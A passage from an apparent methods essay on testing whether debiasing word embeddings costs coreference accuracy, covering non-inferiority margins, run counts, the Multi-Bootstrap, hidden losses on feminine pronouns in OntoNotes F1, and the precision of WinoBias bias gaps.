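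A non-inferiority test suits most claims about debiasing, since few people would object to a higher score. An equivalence test suits the stronger claim that debiasing leaves accuracy unchanged. Neither test can show that the loss is exactly zero. *Through the looking glass* points out that showing this would take an infinite sample.

### An example with a margin of 0.5

Suppose the margin is 0.5 points, a single run has a standard deviation of 0.3, and debiasing truly has no effect on F1. Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which for the coreference check is the number of runs with each set of vectors:

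*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × σ² / Δ² = 2 × 8.57 × 0.09 / 0.25 = 6.2

Here σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each test, and the 1.282 from requiring 80% power. Rounding up gives 7 runs with the original vectors and 7 with the debiased ones.

Singh calculates sample sizes with 0.84 instead of 1.282, which would give only 5 runs. Each test would then have an 80% chance of success, but both would succeed only about 60% of the time. Non-inferiority needs only one test, so 0.84 is the right value and 5 runs are enough.

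With 7 runs per set, the standard error of the loss is 0.3 × √(2/7) = 0.16 points. A 90% interval based on the t-distribution extends 0.29 points on either side of the average loss. The table shows three invented results.

| Outcome | Average loss | 90% interval | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss excluded | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.39 | Any loss is smaller than 0.5 |
| Loss shown | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.19 | The loss is larger than 0.5 |
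| Undecided | 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 | The loss could be zero or slightly above 0.5 |

An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in the undecided case, because the 95% interval also includes zero. Many papers would report this result as comparable performance. In *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, Axelsson (2025) warns that medical researchers fairly often present inconclusive results as support for non-inferiority or even equivalence.

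A loss can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. With 30 runs per set, for example, an average loss of 0.2 would have a 90% interval from 0.07 to 0.33. Debiasing would have lowered the score, but by less than the margin.

Seven runs are enough only if the true loss is zero. The closer the true loss is to the margin, the more runs are needed to tell the two apart. The next table gives the number of runs needed per set for a margin of 0.5, calculated here with the same standard deviation and 80% power.

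| True loss | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 112 | 112 |

The typical published loss is about 0.3 points. If that is the true loss, a researcher would need 28 runs per set to show that it is below 0.5 points. Assuming a loss of zero would lead the researcher to plan too few runs.

Most papers report one run per set and no margin, but a reader can still calculate the smallest margin the scores would have supported. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin at which its equivalence test succeeds. For the coreference check, this margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. With one run per set, the standard error is 0.42, so a published loss of 0.3 supports a margin of 0.3 + 0.7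 = 1.0 point. To meet a non-inferiority margin of 0.5 with single runs, the debiased system would have to score about 0.2 points higher than the original.

Combining the results of the three main debiasing papers doesn't rule out an average loss above 0.5 points either. The upper limit for that loss was 0.54 or 0.65 points, depending on the assumed standard deviation. Both limits are well below 1 point.

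### Choosing the margin

A margin should be the largest loss of accuracy that someone would accept. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing it on a practical constraint, such as an energy budget or a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. OntoNotes F1 has no obvious equivalent, but there are at least three ways to set a margin for it.

One way to set the margin is to use a share of what the embeddings contribute. Axelsson describes a similar rule for drug trials, in which researchers take the 95% interval for the standard drug's advantage over a placebo and set the margin at no more than half its lower limit. Removing GloVe from the 2017 system lowered F1 by 2.4 points. If each of the two scores came from a single run with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lower limit is 2.4 − 0.83, or about 1.6, so the margin would be at most 0.8 points.

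This approach ties the margin to the benefit of using embeddings, which prevents a researcher from calling nearly useless vectors non-inferior. But it is lenient. The European Medicines Agency distinguishes between showing that a treatment works better than nothing and showing that it works almost as well as the standard. The rule of one half is designed to show the first, but debiasing papers claim the second. A method could remove a third of GloVe's contribution and still meet a margin of 0.8. A smaller share, such as a tenth, would give a margin of 0.24, but there is no reason to choose a tenth over a fifth. The contribution also depends on the system, and would probably be smaller in one with contextual vectors, which would require a smaller margin.

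Another approach is to base the margin on the gains that researchers treat as progress. Axelsson argues that if a field considers an improvement of a certain size noteworthy, it would be irrational to dismiss a difference of about that size as unimportant in an equivalence trial. Before the 2017 system, the two best coreference systems were 0.4 points apart, which suggests a margin below 0.4.

Some of those gains, however, may be due to chance. Card and colleagues collected claims of improvement on a group of language benchmarks. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was 0.6 to 1.7 points, while the smallest gain those tests could reliably detect was 1.0 to 5.3 points. The size of a publishable gain is also a poor guide to whether users would notice it.

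The harm that errors cause users is the most relevant basis for deciding how large a loss to accept, and the hardest to measure. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same once their back pain changes by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. A comparable study of coreference could lower a system's accuracy by known amounts and find when people start to notice errors in, say, summaries of medical records. There doesn't seem to be such a study for OntoNotes F1.

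Such a study would apply only to the use it tested, because the same wrong link may be harmless in a search engine and serious in a medical record. Axelsson adds that a change that matters to an individual is not always the right margin for a group average. An average loss of 0.5 points could mean a barely noticeable loss in every document, or bad errors in a few documents and no change in most.

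When none of these approaches works, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to study. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) similarly sets a margin of 2 points for the accuracy of decision models, the smallest that its 2,000 test items can resolve, and advises a smaller one when wrong actions would have serious consequences. This is practical, but the weaker the experiment, the larger the loss it allows. A researcher with one run per set would get an equivalence margin of about 1.2 points, half of what GloVe contributes.

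Assuming a true loss of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the possible margins have very different costs:

| Basis for the margin | Margin | Runs per set for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Half the lower limit of GloVe's contribution | 0.8 | 3 |
| Example above | 0.5 | 7 |
| Gap between the two best systems before 2017 | 0.4 | 10 |
| A tenth of GloVe's contribution | 0.24 | 27 |

(The formula is slightly too optimistic for very small numbers of runs, so the first row would need at least one more.)

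A margin of 0.5 is about a fifth of GloVe's contribution and slightly more than the gap between those two systems. It is a reasonable compromise for a first experiment, though somewhat generous. Halving the margin would take about four times as many runs.

Whatever the margin, each debiasing method should always be compared with the original vectors. If each new method is tested only against the previous one, small losses can add up. With a margin of 0.5 points, the third method could be almost 1.5 points worse than the original vectors without failing any test. Axelsson describes the same danger in medicine, where critics call it "biocreep". It could easily happen with debiasing, since new methods often build on older ones.

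### Checking that the experiment could have found a loss

A flaw that makes two systems look more alike makes a difference harder to find but non-inferiority easier to show. The European Medicines Agency therefore asks for evidence of assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to detect a difference if one exists. Random variation between runs is less of a danger than a flaw that shrinks the difference, because random variation widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show.

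The coreference check may understate the loss from debiasing, because the system also uses unaltered Turian or ELMo vectors, which can make up for what the debiased ones have lost. A system could then pass a strict non-inferiority test partly because it hardly needs the debiased vectors.

Drug trials can check their sensitivity by including a third group that gets a placebo, although this is often unethical when an effective treatment exists. Coreference research doesn't have this problem, so a researcher can train a third set of runs with no GloVe vectors and compare them with the original. If their F1 is about 2.4 points lower, the check can detect badly damaged vectors. If it is only 0.3 points lower, a margin of 0.5 is meaningless, because a system with no GloVe vectors could pass. The extra runs would also give a better estimate of GloVe's contribution than the single published figure.

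### The Multi-Bootstrap

The intervals in the example cover chance in training but treat the test documents as fixed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, introduced a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that covers both. It extends the ordinary bootstrap by resampling the training runs along with the test items:

1. Train several systems of each kind with different seeds, and save every system's answers on every test item.
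2. Draw a new set of seeds at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as before. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Score the drawn systems on the drawn items. Average the scores for each kind of system, and record the difference between the two averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a 95% interval.

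Treated and untreated systems must be scored on the same drawn items. If each treated system started as a copy of a particular untreated one, their seeds must also be drawn as a pair, so that whatever the two have in common doesn't add to the uncertainty. If the systems were trained separately, the seeds for each kind are drawn separately.

The one-sided p-value is the share of draws in which the difference falls on the wrong side of zero. Sellam and colleagues also allow thresholds other than zero, so the method can test for non-inferiority. With a margin of 0.5, the p-value would be the share of draws in which the loss is 0.5 or more.

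For OntoNotes, the items to draw are again whole documents, not single mentions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for prediction models with data clustered this way. Sellam and colleagues proved that their method works for scores that are simple averages over items, such as accuracy. They expect it to work for many other scores, but their proof does not cover F1 on OntoNotes.

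Systems with different static vectors should usually count as unpaired, even if they use the same seeds, because their training diverges from the first step. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with fewer than about eight runs and recommends an interval based on the t-distribution instead. So seven runs per set are slightly too few for the Multi-Bootstrap, and ten or more would be safer.

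### Gender swapping in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias in coreference. They trained the language model BERT 25 times from scratch, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training text. They then trained a copy of each model for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They froze the weights of all 50 models and trained five small coreference systems on top of each using OntoNotes, which gave them 125 systems with gender swapping and 125 without.

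The systems were tested on Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences that pair 60 occupations with male, female or neutral pronouns. How far each system favoured one gender was measured for each occupation, and these scores were correlated with US employment statistics. A correlation near zero means the system's preferences don't follow the real gender balance of occupations.

| | Without swapping | With swapping | Difference | p-value |
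|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 62.3% | −0.4 points | 0.21 |
| Bias correlation | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |

(The accuracy difference is 0.4 rather than 0.3 because of rounding.)

Swapping clearly reduced bias, but it took many models to establish this. The bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 among the original BERT models and from about 0 to 0.4 among the models with swapping. A researcher comparing just one separately trained model of each kind could easily have found that swapping increased bias.

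The accuracy result is less clear. Sellam and colleagues correctly call the change small and not statistically significant, but they didn't test whether it falls within an acceptable margin. If the bootstrap differences roughly follow a normal distribution, a one-sided p-value of 0.21 for a loss of 0.4 points implies a standard error of about 0.5. The 90% interval would then run from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.2, so even with 250 coreference systems, this experiment can't rule out a loss of one point.

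The loss is also measured in accuracy on Winogender. The published comparison doesn't include the systems' F1 scores on OntoNotes, the dataset they were trained on. Accuracy on Winogender's short, artificial sentences is weak evidence of how well a system tracks references to people in a news story, so the result can't show whether gender swapping affects ordinary coreference.

### What happens when one source of chance is missing

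Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new BERT models entirely on gender-swapped text and compared them with the models that had only the extra 50,000 steps. Accuracy hardly differed (62.2% against 62.3%, p = 0.416). The bias correlation fell from 0.256 to 0.192, and they calculated its p-value in three ways:

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the fall in bias |
|---|---|
| BERT models only | 0.005 |
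| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The evidence for an extra benefit is weak when both sources of chance, the models and the occupations, are included. Resampling only the models would have made the fall look highly significant, but that p-value would apply only to these 60 occupations. Likewise, a p-value from resampling only the occupations would apply only to these 50 models.

The same omission would make the seven-run example too optimistic. Judging from the Bengali coreference results, the choice of test documents alone adds an uncertainty of about ±0.25 points to a difference on OntoNotes, or a standard error of 0.13. Combining this with the standard error of 0.16 from training gives about 0.20. The chance of showing equivalence with a margin of 0.5 then falls below 60%, and restoring it to 80% takes about 14 runs per set. These figures are rough and may count some of the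 variation twice.

Extra training runs can't reduce the part of the standard error that comes from the test documents. If that part is 0.13, no number of runs would give 80% power for an equivalence margin below about 0.37. If it were 0.3, the highest value that the permutation tests on English suggest, the limit would be about 0.9. A margin of 0.24 may therefore be impossible to test on OntoNotes without more test documents.

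## Losses that an overall F1 score can hide

A debiased system can pass a strict non-inferiority test on OntoNotes F1 even if it has become much worse at identifying who "she" refers to. The score covers every kind of mention, and most mentions have nothing to do with gender, so even a large loss on gendered mentions barely changes the total.

### How a large loss becomes a small one

If 3% of the scored links depend on gender cues and debiasing lowers accuracy on those links by 10 points, the overall score falls by about 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points, which is the typical published loss. A loss of 0.3 points could therefore come from a slight decline across all links or a large decline on a small subset of them.

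Gendered pronouns actually make up more than 3% of mentions, but feminine ones make up close to 3%. Lu and Ng (2020) found in *Conundrums in Entity Coreference Resolution* that gendered third-person pronouns, such as "he" and "her", make up 10.7% of OntoNotes mentions, or about 2,100 of the 19,764 in the test set. Webster, Recasens and colleagues give a similar count in *Mind the GAP* (2018) and add that less than a quarter of these pronouns are feminine. The test set therefore has at most about 530 feminine pronouns, or 2.7% of all mentions.

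A 10-point drop in accuracy on all gendered pronouns would lower overall F1 by about 1.1 points, which a well-designed experiment could detect. The same drop on feminine pronouns alone would lower it by less than 0.3 points. If the acceptable loss in overall F1 is 0.5 points, accuracy on feminine pronouns could fall by 18 points and the true overall loss would still be within that limit.

These figures are rough because F1 isn't a plain average over mentions. In B-cubed, for example, a pronoun missing from a cluster also lowers the recall of every other mention in that cluster. One error can therefore lower F1 by more or less than one mention's share, depending on the metric and the size of the cluster.

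Webster and colleagues argue that easy cases in OntoNotes, such as names that match word for word, greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns and obscure how well systems handle those pronouns. The counts by Lu and Ng support this. The table shows some of their classes and, for each, the accuracy of the 2018 coreference system with ELMo vectors on mentions it had correctly detected.

| Kind of mention | Share of mentions | Accuracy |
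|---|---|---|
| Name that repeats an earlier mention exactly | 14.0% | 95.3% |
| Other noun phrase that repeats one exactly | 3.7% | 92.9% |
| "I", "you" and similar pronouns | 16.1% | 90.1% |
| Gendered third-person pronoun | 10.7% | 91.6% |
| Ungendered third-person pronoun | 13.8% | 84.1% |
| Other noun phrase that shares no content word with an earlier mention | 3.3% | 58.6% |

Exact repetitions alone make up 17.7% of mentions. A system can link one "Hong Kong" to another whatever debiasing has done to "nurse".

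Gendered pronouns were also the easiest to resolve, probably because many passages contain only one plausible person. The system needs gender only when both a man and a woman are nearby and grammar or meaning doesn't show which one the pronoun refers to. Even a separate score for gendered pronouns would therefore mix cases that depend on gender with many that don't.

### The gap between "he" and "she" in the baseline

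The 2017 system was already much less accurate on feminine pronouns than on masculine ones before anyone debiased its word vectors. Webster and colleagues checked whether it clustered each gendered pronoun in the OntoNotes test set with a correct name. They ran the same check on older systems, including one by Clark and Manning (2015) and one by Wiseman and colleagues (2016). The table shows the results of this check alongside the overall scores that Lee and colleagues list for these three systems.

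| System | Overall F1 | F1 on masculine pronouns | F1 on feminine pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Manning | 63.0 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Wiseman and colleagues | 64.2 | 61.9 | 58.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 67.2 | 68.9 | 51.9 |

The overall score rises by 4.2 points from the first row to the last, while the score on feminine pronouns falls by 12. Someone choosing among the three systems by overall score would therefore pick the one that scores lowest on feminine pronouns.

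The feminine scores are less certain than the masculine ones because they come from 104 clusters, compared with 403 masculine clusters. Webster and colleagues also ran the systems with their own preprocessing, so the overall scores may not apply exactly to the versions they tested. But a 17-point gap is too large to dismiss, and it appears in the system that most debiasing papers retrain. Debiasing could widen or narrow the gap by several points with almost no effect on the overall F1 score.

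### Removing gender from every word

One result suggests that OntoNotes F1 would barely change even if debiasing did serious damage. *Double-Hard Debias* tests a version of Hard Debias that subtracts the gender direction from every word, including gendered ones such as "mother" and "he". With these embeddings, the coreference system's F1 fell only from 66.5 to 66.0.

If gender matters for resolving English pronouns, a method designed to remove gender information from every word should clearly lower accuracy. Yet it lost only 0.5 points, a difference that chance alone can produce between two single runs. So when a milder method loses 0.3 points, we can't conclude from the score that it kept useful gender information.

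Another explanation is that the system didn't need the gender direction because it could get gender information elsewhere, possibly from the character network, the Turian vectors or the training documents. Even the debiased GloVe vectors still contained some gender information. When a program sorted the neutral words with the strongest original gender leanings into two groups by similarity, the groups matched those leanings 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the number of words, compared with 50% expected by chance.

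On this view, F1 stayed almost the same because the system was almost as good as before. That would be reassuring about the 2017 system, but it would be little evidence about the vectors, because a system with fewer sources of gender information might lose much more accuracy.

The WinoBias results count against the strongest version of this explanation. The same change to the vectors cut the Type 1 bias gap by about 19 points, so the system must have been using the gender direction, at least for occupations. The system may still have had other ways to recognise the gender of "mother".

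Scoring gendered pronouns separately would help decide between the two explanations. If the whole 0.5-point loss fell on them, their accuracy would have dropped by about 5 points. If their accuracy hardly changed, the system was probably getting gender information from elsewhere. *Double-Hard Debias* reports only the overall score for OntoNotes, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A loss that shows up in analogies

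A narrower test of the vectors themselves found a large loss that F1 gave no sign of. The test, called SemBias, comes from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. Each question offers four pairs of words, and the program picks the pair whose difference is most like the difference between "he" and "she":

- one pair that differs in gender by definition, such as waiter/waitress, which is the right answer
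- one stereotyped pair, such as doctor/nurse
- two pairs that have nothing to do with gender, such as dog/cat and cup/lid

Combining 22 definition pairs with 20 stereotyped pairs gives 440 questions. Two definition pairs were not among the words used to train GN-GloVe, so the 40 questions that use them test whether a method works beyond its own word list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row, calculated here from the other two, covers the remaining 400 questions.

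| Questions | GloVe | Hard Debias | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 440 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 97.7 |
| 40 held-out questions | 57.5 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Other 400 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Hard Debias scores 3.9 points higher than the original vectors on the full set but 32.5 points lower on the held-out questions. Those questions are only one eleventh of the total, so a modest gain on the rest was enough to hide the loss.

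A score of 25% matches random guessing among four choices. The wrong answers also fit guessing, with 27.5% going to stereotyped pairs and 47.5% to unrelated ones, where guessing would give 25% and 50%. Hard Debias seems to have removed nearly all the gender information that the test can detect for these words, probably because of errors in its word list.

The evidence is thin because all 40 questions use the same two definition pairs, and two other pairs might have given a very different result. The test also uses the vectors directly, whereas a retrained coreference system could recover some of the lost information.

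Even so, the result shows that F1 can hide a large difference between methods. Hard Debias and GN-GloVe differ by 50 points on the held-out questions, but both scored 66.2 F1 on OntoNotes in the same paper. Someone who looked only at F1 would conclude that they preserve useful information equally well.

### Reversing the genders in OntoNotes

Zhao and colleagues looked for gender bias within OntoNotes. Scoring only the documents with more women would have left too little text, so they used their rules to swap the genders of people in the development documents. They then compared each system's scores on the original and swapped versions, both with placeholders instead of names.

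The 2017 system scored 66.4 on the original documents and 65.9 on the reversed ones. The older feature-based system fell from 61.3 to 60.3. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the 2017 system did not get significantly worse, and that gender-biased cues often don't affect a system's output when the text contains enough other evidence.

Unlike most of the published F1 comparisons, this one scores the same trained system twice, so the 0.5-point drop doesn't come from a difference between two training runs. But it is still a change in the overall score. If gendered pronouns are as common in the development documents as in the test set, and they account for the whole drop, accuracy on them fell by about 5 points in the 2017 system and 9 in the older one. Those would be noticeable losses between two versions that are supposed to differ only in gender.

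Some of the drop may come from faulty swaps, which would lower the score on the reversed documents even for an unbiased system. Zhao and colleagues say that because of such errors the test gives a lower bound on bias, but it seems more accurate to say that the errors could exaggerate it. Dilution, by contrast, makes a real problem look small.

The placeholders limit the test too, because they rule out names as a clue to gender.

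Adding the reversed documents to the usual check would be useful. In them, more than 80% of the entities with gendered pronouns are female instead of male. A researcher could score the original and debiased systems on both the original and reversed documents. If debiasing works as intended, it should narrow the gap between a system's scores on the two sets without lowering its score on the original documents.

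### Totals and types of mention

Breaking a score down by type of mention can change which system looks better. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* averaged B-cubed over the mentions of one type at a time. The table shows its results on OntoNotes for two recent systems, LinkAppend and LingMess.

| Type of mention | Example | Test mentions | LinkAppend | LingMess |
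|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 19,764 | 82.6 | 79.5 |
| Generic | "a farm" | 1,182 | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| Compound modifier | "Taiwan" in "Taiwan authorities" | 412 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Nested | "himself" in "he himself" | 247 | 54.1 | 55.6 |

LinkAppend scores 3.1 points higher overall but slightly lower on compound modifiers and nested mentions. Its overall score of 82.6 also doesn't show that it scores below 61 on two of the three types. If it got every nested mention wrong, its overall score would fall by only about 0.7 points.

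None of these types concerns gender, but the same method would work for mentions such as "she" and "her". A researcher can apply it to the systems' existing answers without new annotation or training.

A breakdown of the F1 score can't show errors on links that the annotators never marked. Zeldes (2021), in *Can we Fix the Scope for Coreference?*, describes several kinds of links that the OntoNotes rules leave out. The rules exclude repeated generic phrases, so two mentions of "program trading" in the same article are not linked. They also exclude the link between a person and a description after "is", as in "Kim is a teacher". This omission matters for debiasing because such sentences are a common way to state someone's occupation. If debiasing changed how a system handled the link between "Kim" and "a teacher", getting that link right would not raise the system's OntoNotes F1.

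### Pronouns in real and invented sentences

WinoBias tests pronouns directly, but success on its invented sentences doesn't guarantee success on real ones, so a good WinoBias score doesn't rule out losses that the overall F1 score hides. In a doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) compared systems on 11 sets of pronouns. Six came from existing text, including OntoNotes, and five consisted of difficult examples in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which is also the model for WinoBias. The experiments first appeared in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (2024).

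Each question gives the system a pronoun and two candidates, only one of which is correct. Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model given 32 worked examples, was more accurate than Maverick, a specialised coreference system, on four of the five challenge sets, but Maverick was generally more accurate on the pronouns from existing text.

So a debiased system's better score on anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences may not carry over to news stories. The set-up in the thesis could be adapted to test this. For real text, Porada used pronouns with one correct candidate in the same sentence or the two before it, and picked a wrong candidate at random from the same passage. A researcher could instead choose a person of the other gender as the wrong candidate. The questions would then test whether the system can still use gender when it helps, an ability that debiasing could weaken.

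### What to report besides the total

The most useful addition is to report separate scores for masculine and feminine pronouns before and after debiasing, as well as the gap between them. OntoNotes has about 530 feminine test pronouns, so at 90% accuracy the choice of pronouns alone creates an uncertainty of about ±2.6 points. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the pronouns refer to the same few people. A test on OntoNotes can therefore detect a 10-point loss on feminine pronouns, but probably not a 2-point loss.

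GAP, a larger dataset that Webster and colleagues built from Wikipedia, has a test set of 2,000 passages, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. Each passage names two people to whom the pronoun might refer. The 2017 system scored 67.7 on masculine pronouns and 60.0 on feminine ones. A simple rule that mostly matches a pronoun with a name in the same grammatical role, such as subject with subject, scored higher on both, with 69.4 and 64.4.

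The two people in a GAP passage always have the same gender. A system that could no longer tell that Mary is a woman would lose little accuracy when choosing between Mary and Susan. GAP is therefore a good test of whether a system treats men and women equally, but a weak test of whether debiasing removed useful gender information. Passages with one man and one woman would test that better.

Singular "they" needs its own test because OntoNotes has few examples. *A Predictive Model for Notional Anaphora in English* (2018) found 207 clear cases in the whole corpus of a gender-neutral "they" referring to a singular phrase. If these are spread evenly, about 22 are in the test set, and a system that got them all wrong would lose only about 0.1 points of F1. Winogender is a better source because 240 of its 720 sentences use a neutral pronoun. Rudinger and colleagues created it for a 2018 paper that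 is also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*.

Names also need a separate score, especially names that don't occur in the training documents. Lu and Ng reversed the spelling of names in the training data, such as "Htims" for "Smith", so that every name in the test set was new to the system. The F1 of the 2018 system with ELMo fell from 73.0 to 46.2. Much of this drop came from failing to recognise names as mentions, so it overstates the problem with ordinary new names. But it suggests that the system relies heavily on names it has already seen. The training documents can make up for gender information missing from the vectors only for those names, so a loss could be larger in practice than on OntoNotes.

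Scores by genre could show whether a loss is concentrated in one genre, such as telephone calls. Each of the seven genres would have about 50 test documents on average, however, so the uncertainty from the choice of documents would be about 2.6 times as large as for the full set, and differences of a few tenths of a point between genres would not be meaningful.

OntoGUM is useful for testing other kinds of text because it follows the OntoNotes annotation rules but adds genres such as web forums and video blogs. In *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, LinkAppend's F1 fell from 83.3 on OntoNotes to 70.7 on OntoGUM. Part of the drop came from differences in how the annotators applied the rules, so the absolute score is hard to interpret. Comparing the original and debiased systems on OntoGUM avoids most of this problem, since both are scored against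 the same annotations. But OntoGUM has only 2,707 test mentions, too few for precise scores for each gender.

Reporting many scores also increases the risk of a false positive. If a researcher tests ten independent breakdowns at the 5% level and debiasing has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. It is better to choose one or two main scores in advance, such as accuracy on feminine pronouns, and set a margin for each. Researchers can then use the other breakdowns to decide what to test next.

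## Weighing lost accuracy against reduced bias

A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if debiasing removes a lot of bias, so the bias scores need as much scrutiny as F1. The gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences may shrink only because results on the pro-stereotypical ones got worse, and different tests of bias often give conflicting results for the same method.

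### Where the smaller gap comes from

*Double-Hard Debias* has the fullest set of WinoBias scores for the 2017 coreference system. The gaps in this table come from subtracting the published scores, so a few differ from the gaps printed in the paper by up to half a point.

| Vectors | Type 1 pro | Type 1 anti | Type 1 gap | Type 2 pro | Type 2 anti | Type 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 77.7 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 82.7 | 67.5 | 15.2 |
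| Hard Debias | 72.3 | 52.7 | 19.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 2.3 |
| Hard Debias on every word | 69.0 | 58.6 | 10.4 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| GN-GloVe | 68.4 | 56.5 | 11.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 6.9 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 66.7 | 56.6 | 10.1 | 79.0 | 72.3 | 6.7 |
| Gender-preserving debiasing | 72.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 8.5 |
| Gender-preserving debiasing of GN-GloVe | 70.0 | 54.5 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 70.7 | 9.2 |
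| Double-Hard Debias | 66.0 | 58.3 | 7.7 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 0.9 |

Double-Hard Debias cut the Type 1 gap by 21.8 points. The pro-stereotypical score fell by 11.7 points and the anti-stereotypical score rose by 10.1, so 54% of the reduction came from doing worse on pro-stereotypical sentences. That share was between 53% and 60% for five of the other six debiased sets, and 46% for Hard Debias applied to every word.

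The average of the two Type 1 scores stayed between 61.6 and 63.8 for all eight sets of vectors. A simple model, made up here for illustration, explains why it changed so little. Suppose the system works out the answer in a share *k* of the sentences and guesses between the two occupations in the rest, leaning towards the stereotype. A stronger lean gains as many correct answers on pro-stereotypical sentences as it loses on anti-stereotypical ones, so the average is always *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An average of 63% means that *k* is 26%, and removing the lean would bring both scores to 63%. The model is rough, because F1 isn't quite the share of correct answers and a system can leave a pronoun unlinked.

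The full set of debiasing methods from Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern. On the Type 1 test sentences, one score fell from 74.9 to 62.4 and the other rose from 47.7 to 60.3, so the average stayed at 61.3. Debiasing redistributed the errors without reducing them. Raising both scores would require more world knowledge, which debiasing doesn't supply.

Whether the redistribution helps depends on how often real cases match the stereotype. In WinoBias exactly half do. In the labour statistics behind it, the more common gender makes up 75.5% of workers, averaged over the 40 occupations. If 75.5% of real sentences were pro-stereotypical, the Type 1 scores would be:

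- original vectors: 0.755 × 77.7 + 0.245 × 48.2 = 70.5
- Double-Hard Debias: 0.755 × 66.0 + 0.245 × 58.3 = 64.1

By this calculation, debiasing lowers the score by 6.4 points on sentences like these. It benefits people whose gender is rare in their occupation, such as female carpenters, for whom the original system scores below 50.

On Type 2 sentences, by contrast, Double-Hard Debias raised both scores, and their average rose from 75.1 to 85.0. With the same weights as before, the weighted score would rise from 79.0 to 85.2. Sentence structure gives the answer in Type 2, so a system that stops relying on gender has a better cue to use. Debiasing therefore improved accuracy as well as fairness on these sentences, but OntoNotes F1 did not reflect the gain.

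A smaller Type 2 gap doesn't always come with higher accuracy. The package from Zhao and colleagues cut the gap on the Type 2 test sentences from 11.3 to 0.4, almost entirely because the pro-stereotypical score fell from 88.6 to 78.4. The anti-stereotypical score rose only from 77.3 to 78.0. The average fell by 4.7 points, although it had risen by 0.4 on the development sentences. Judged by the gap alone, this result would look as good as the one for Double-Hard Debias, so papers should always report the average alongside the gap.

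### How precise the gap is

Each half of a WinoBias test has only 396 sentences. If a system gets 60% of them right, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 396), or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent halves is 3.5 points, so the difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points.

The halves aren't independent, because they contain the same sentences with the pronouns swapped. If a system gives matching answers to most pairs, the gap is more precise than it would be with independent halves. Zhao and colleagues tested an older, feature-based system on the development sentences and found that a gap of 1.9 points was statistically significant while one of 3.6 was not. A gap of 1.9 points is only seven or eight sentences, but it can be significant if the system gives matching answers to nearly all the other pairs.

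The difference between two systems' gaps is more uncertain, at about ±10 points under the same assumptions. Variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of about 4 points, widens the margin to about ±15 points. Falls of 20 points are therefore real. Double-Hard Debias has the smallest Type 1 gap in the table, but its 2.4-point lead over GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate is too small to support a ranking.

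The evidence that debiasing reduces bias is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy. A 20-point fall in the bias gap exceeds its margin of error, but the typical F1 loss of 0.3 points is well within the ±0.8 points that chance can produce between single runs.

Reporting the gap without its sign can also distort a comparison. In Dawkins's experiments with gender-swapped training data, INLP scored 66.2 on pro-stereotypical sentences and 59.1 on anti-stereotypical ones. GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate scored 59.0 and 66.0. The paper lists the gaps as 7.1 and 7.0, although they have opposite signs.

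With swapped data, the GN-GloVe system's gap went from 2.3 to −7.0, past zero in the direction debiasing was meant to push it. Ignoring the sign makes this look like a tripling of bias. RAN-Debias with swapped data also had a reversed gap, with scores of 60.1 and 63.8. Either reversal could be chance, but they suggest that combining two methods can overcorrect.

### Second-order bias

WinoBias tests only one kind of bias, the link between an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Dawkins built a second test, SoWinoBias, from sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." The pronoun always refers to the occupation named second. This example is pro-stereotypical because nursing and descriptions of people's looks are both associated with women. Swapping "doctor" and "nurse" makes it anti-stereotypical. A difference in accuracy between the two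 kinds of sentence is called second-order bias, since the system must be connecting the occupation and the description through their gender associations.

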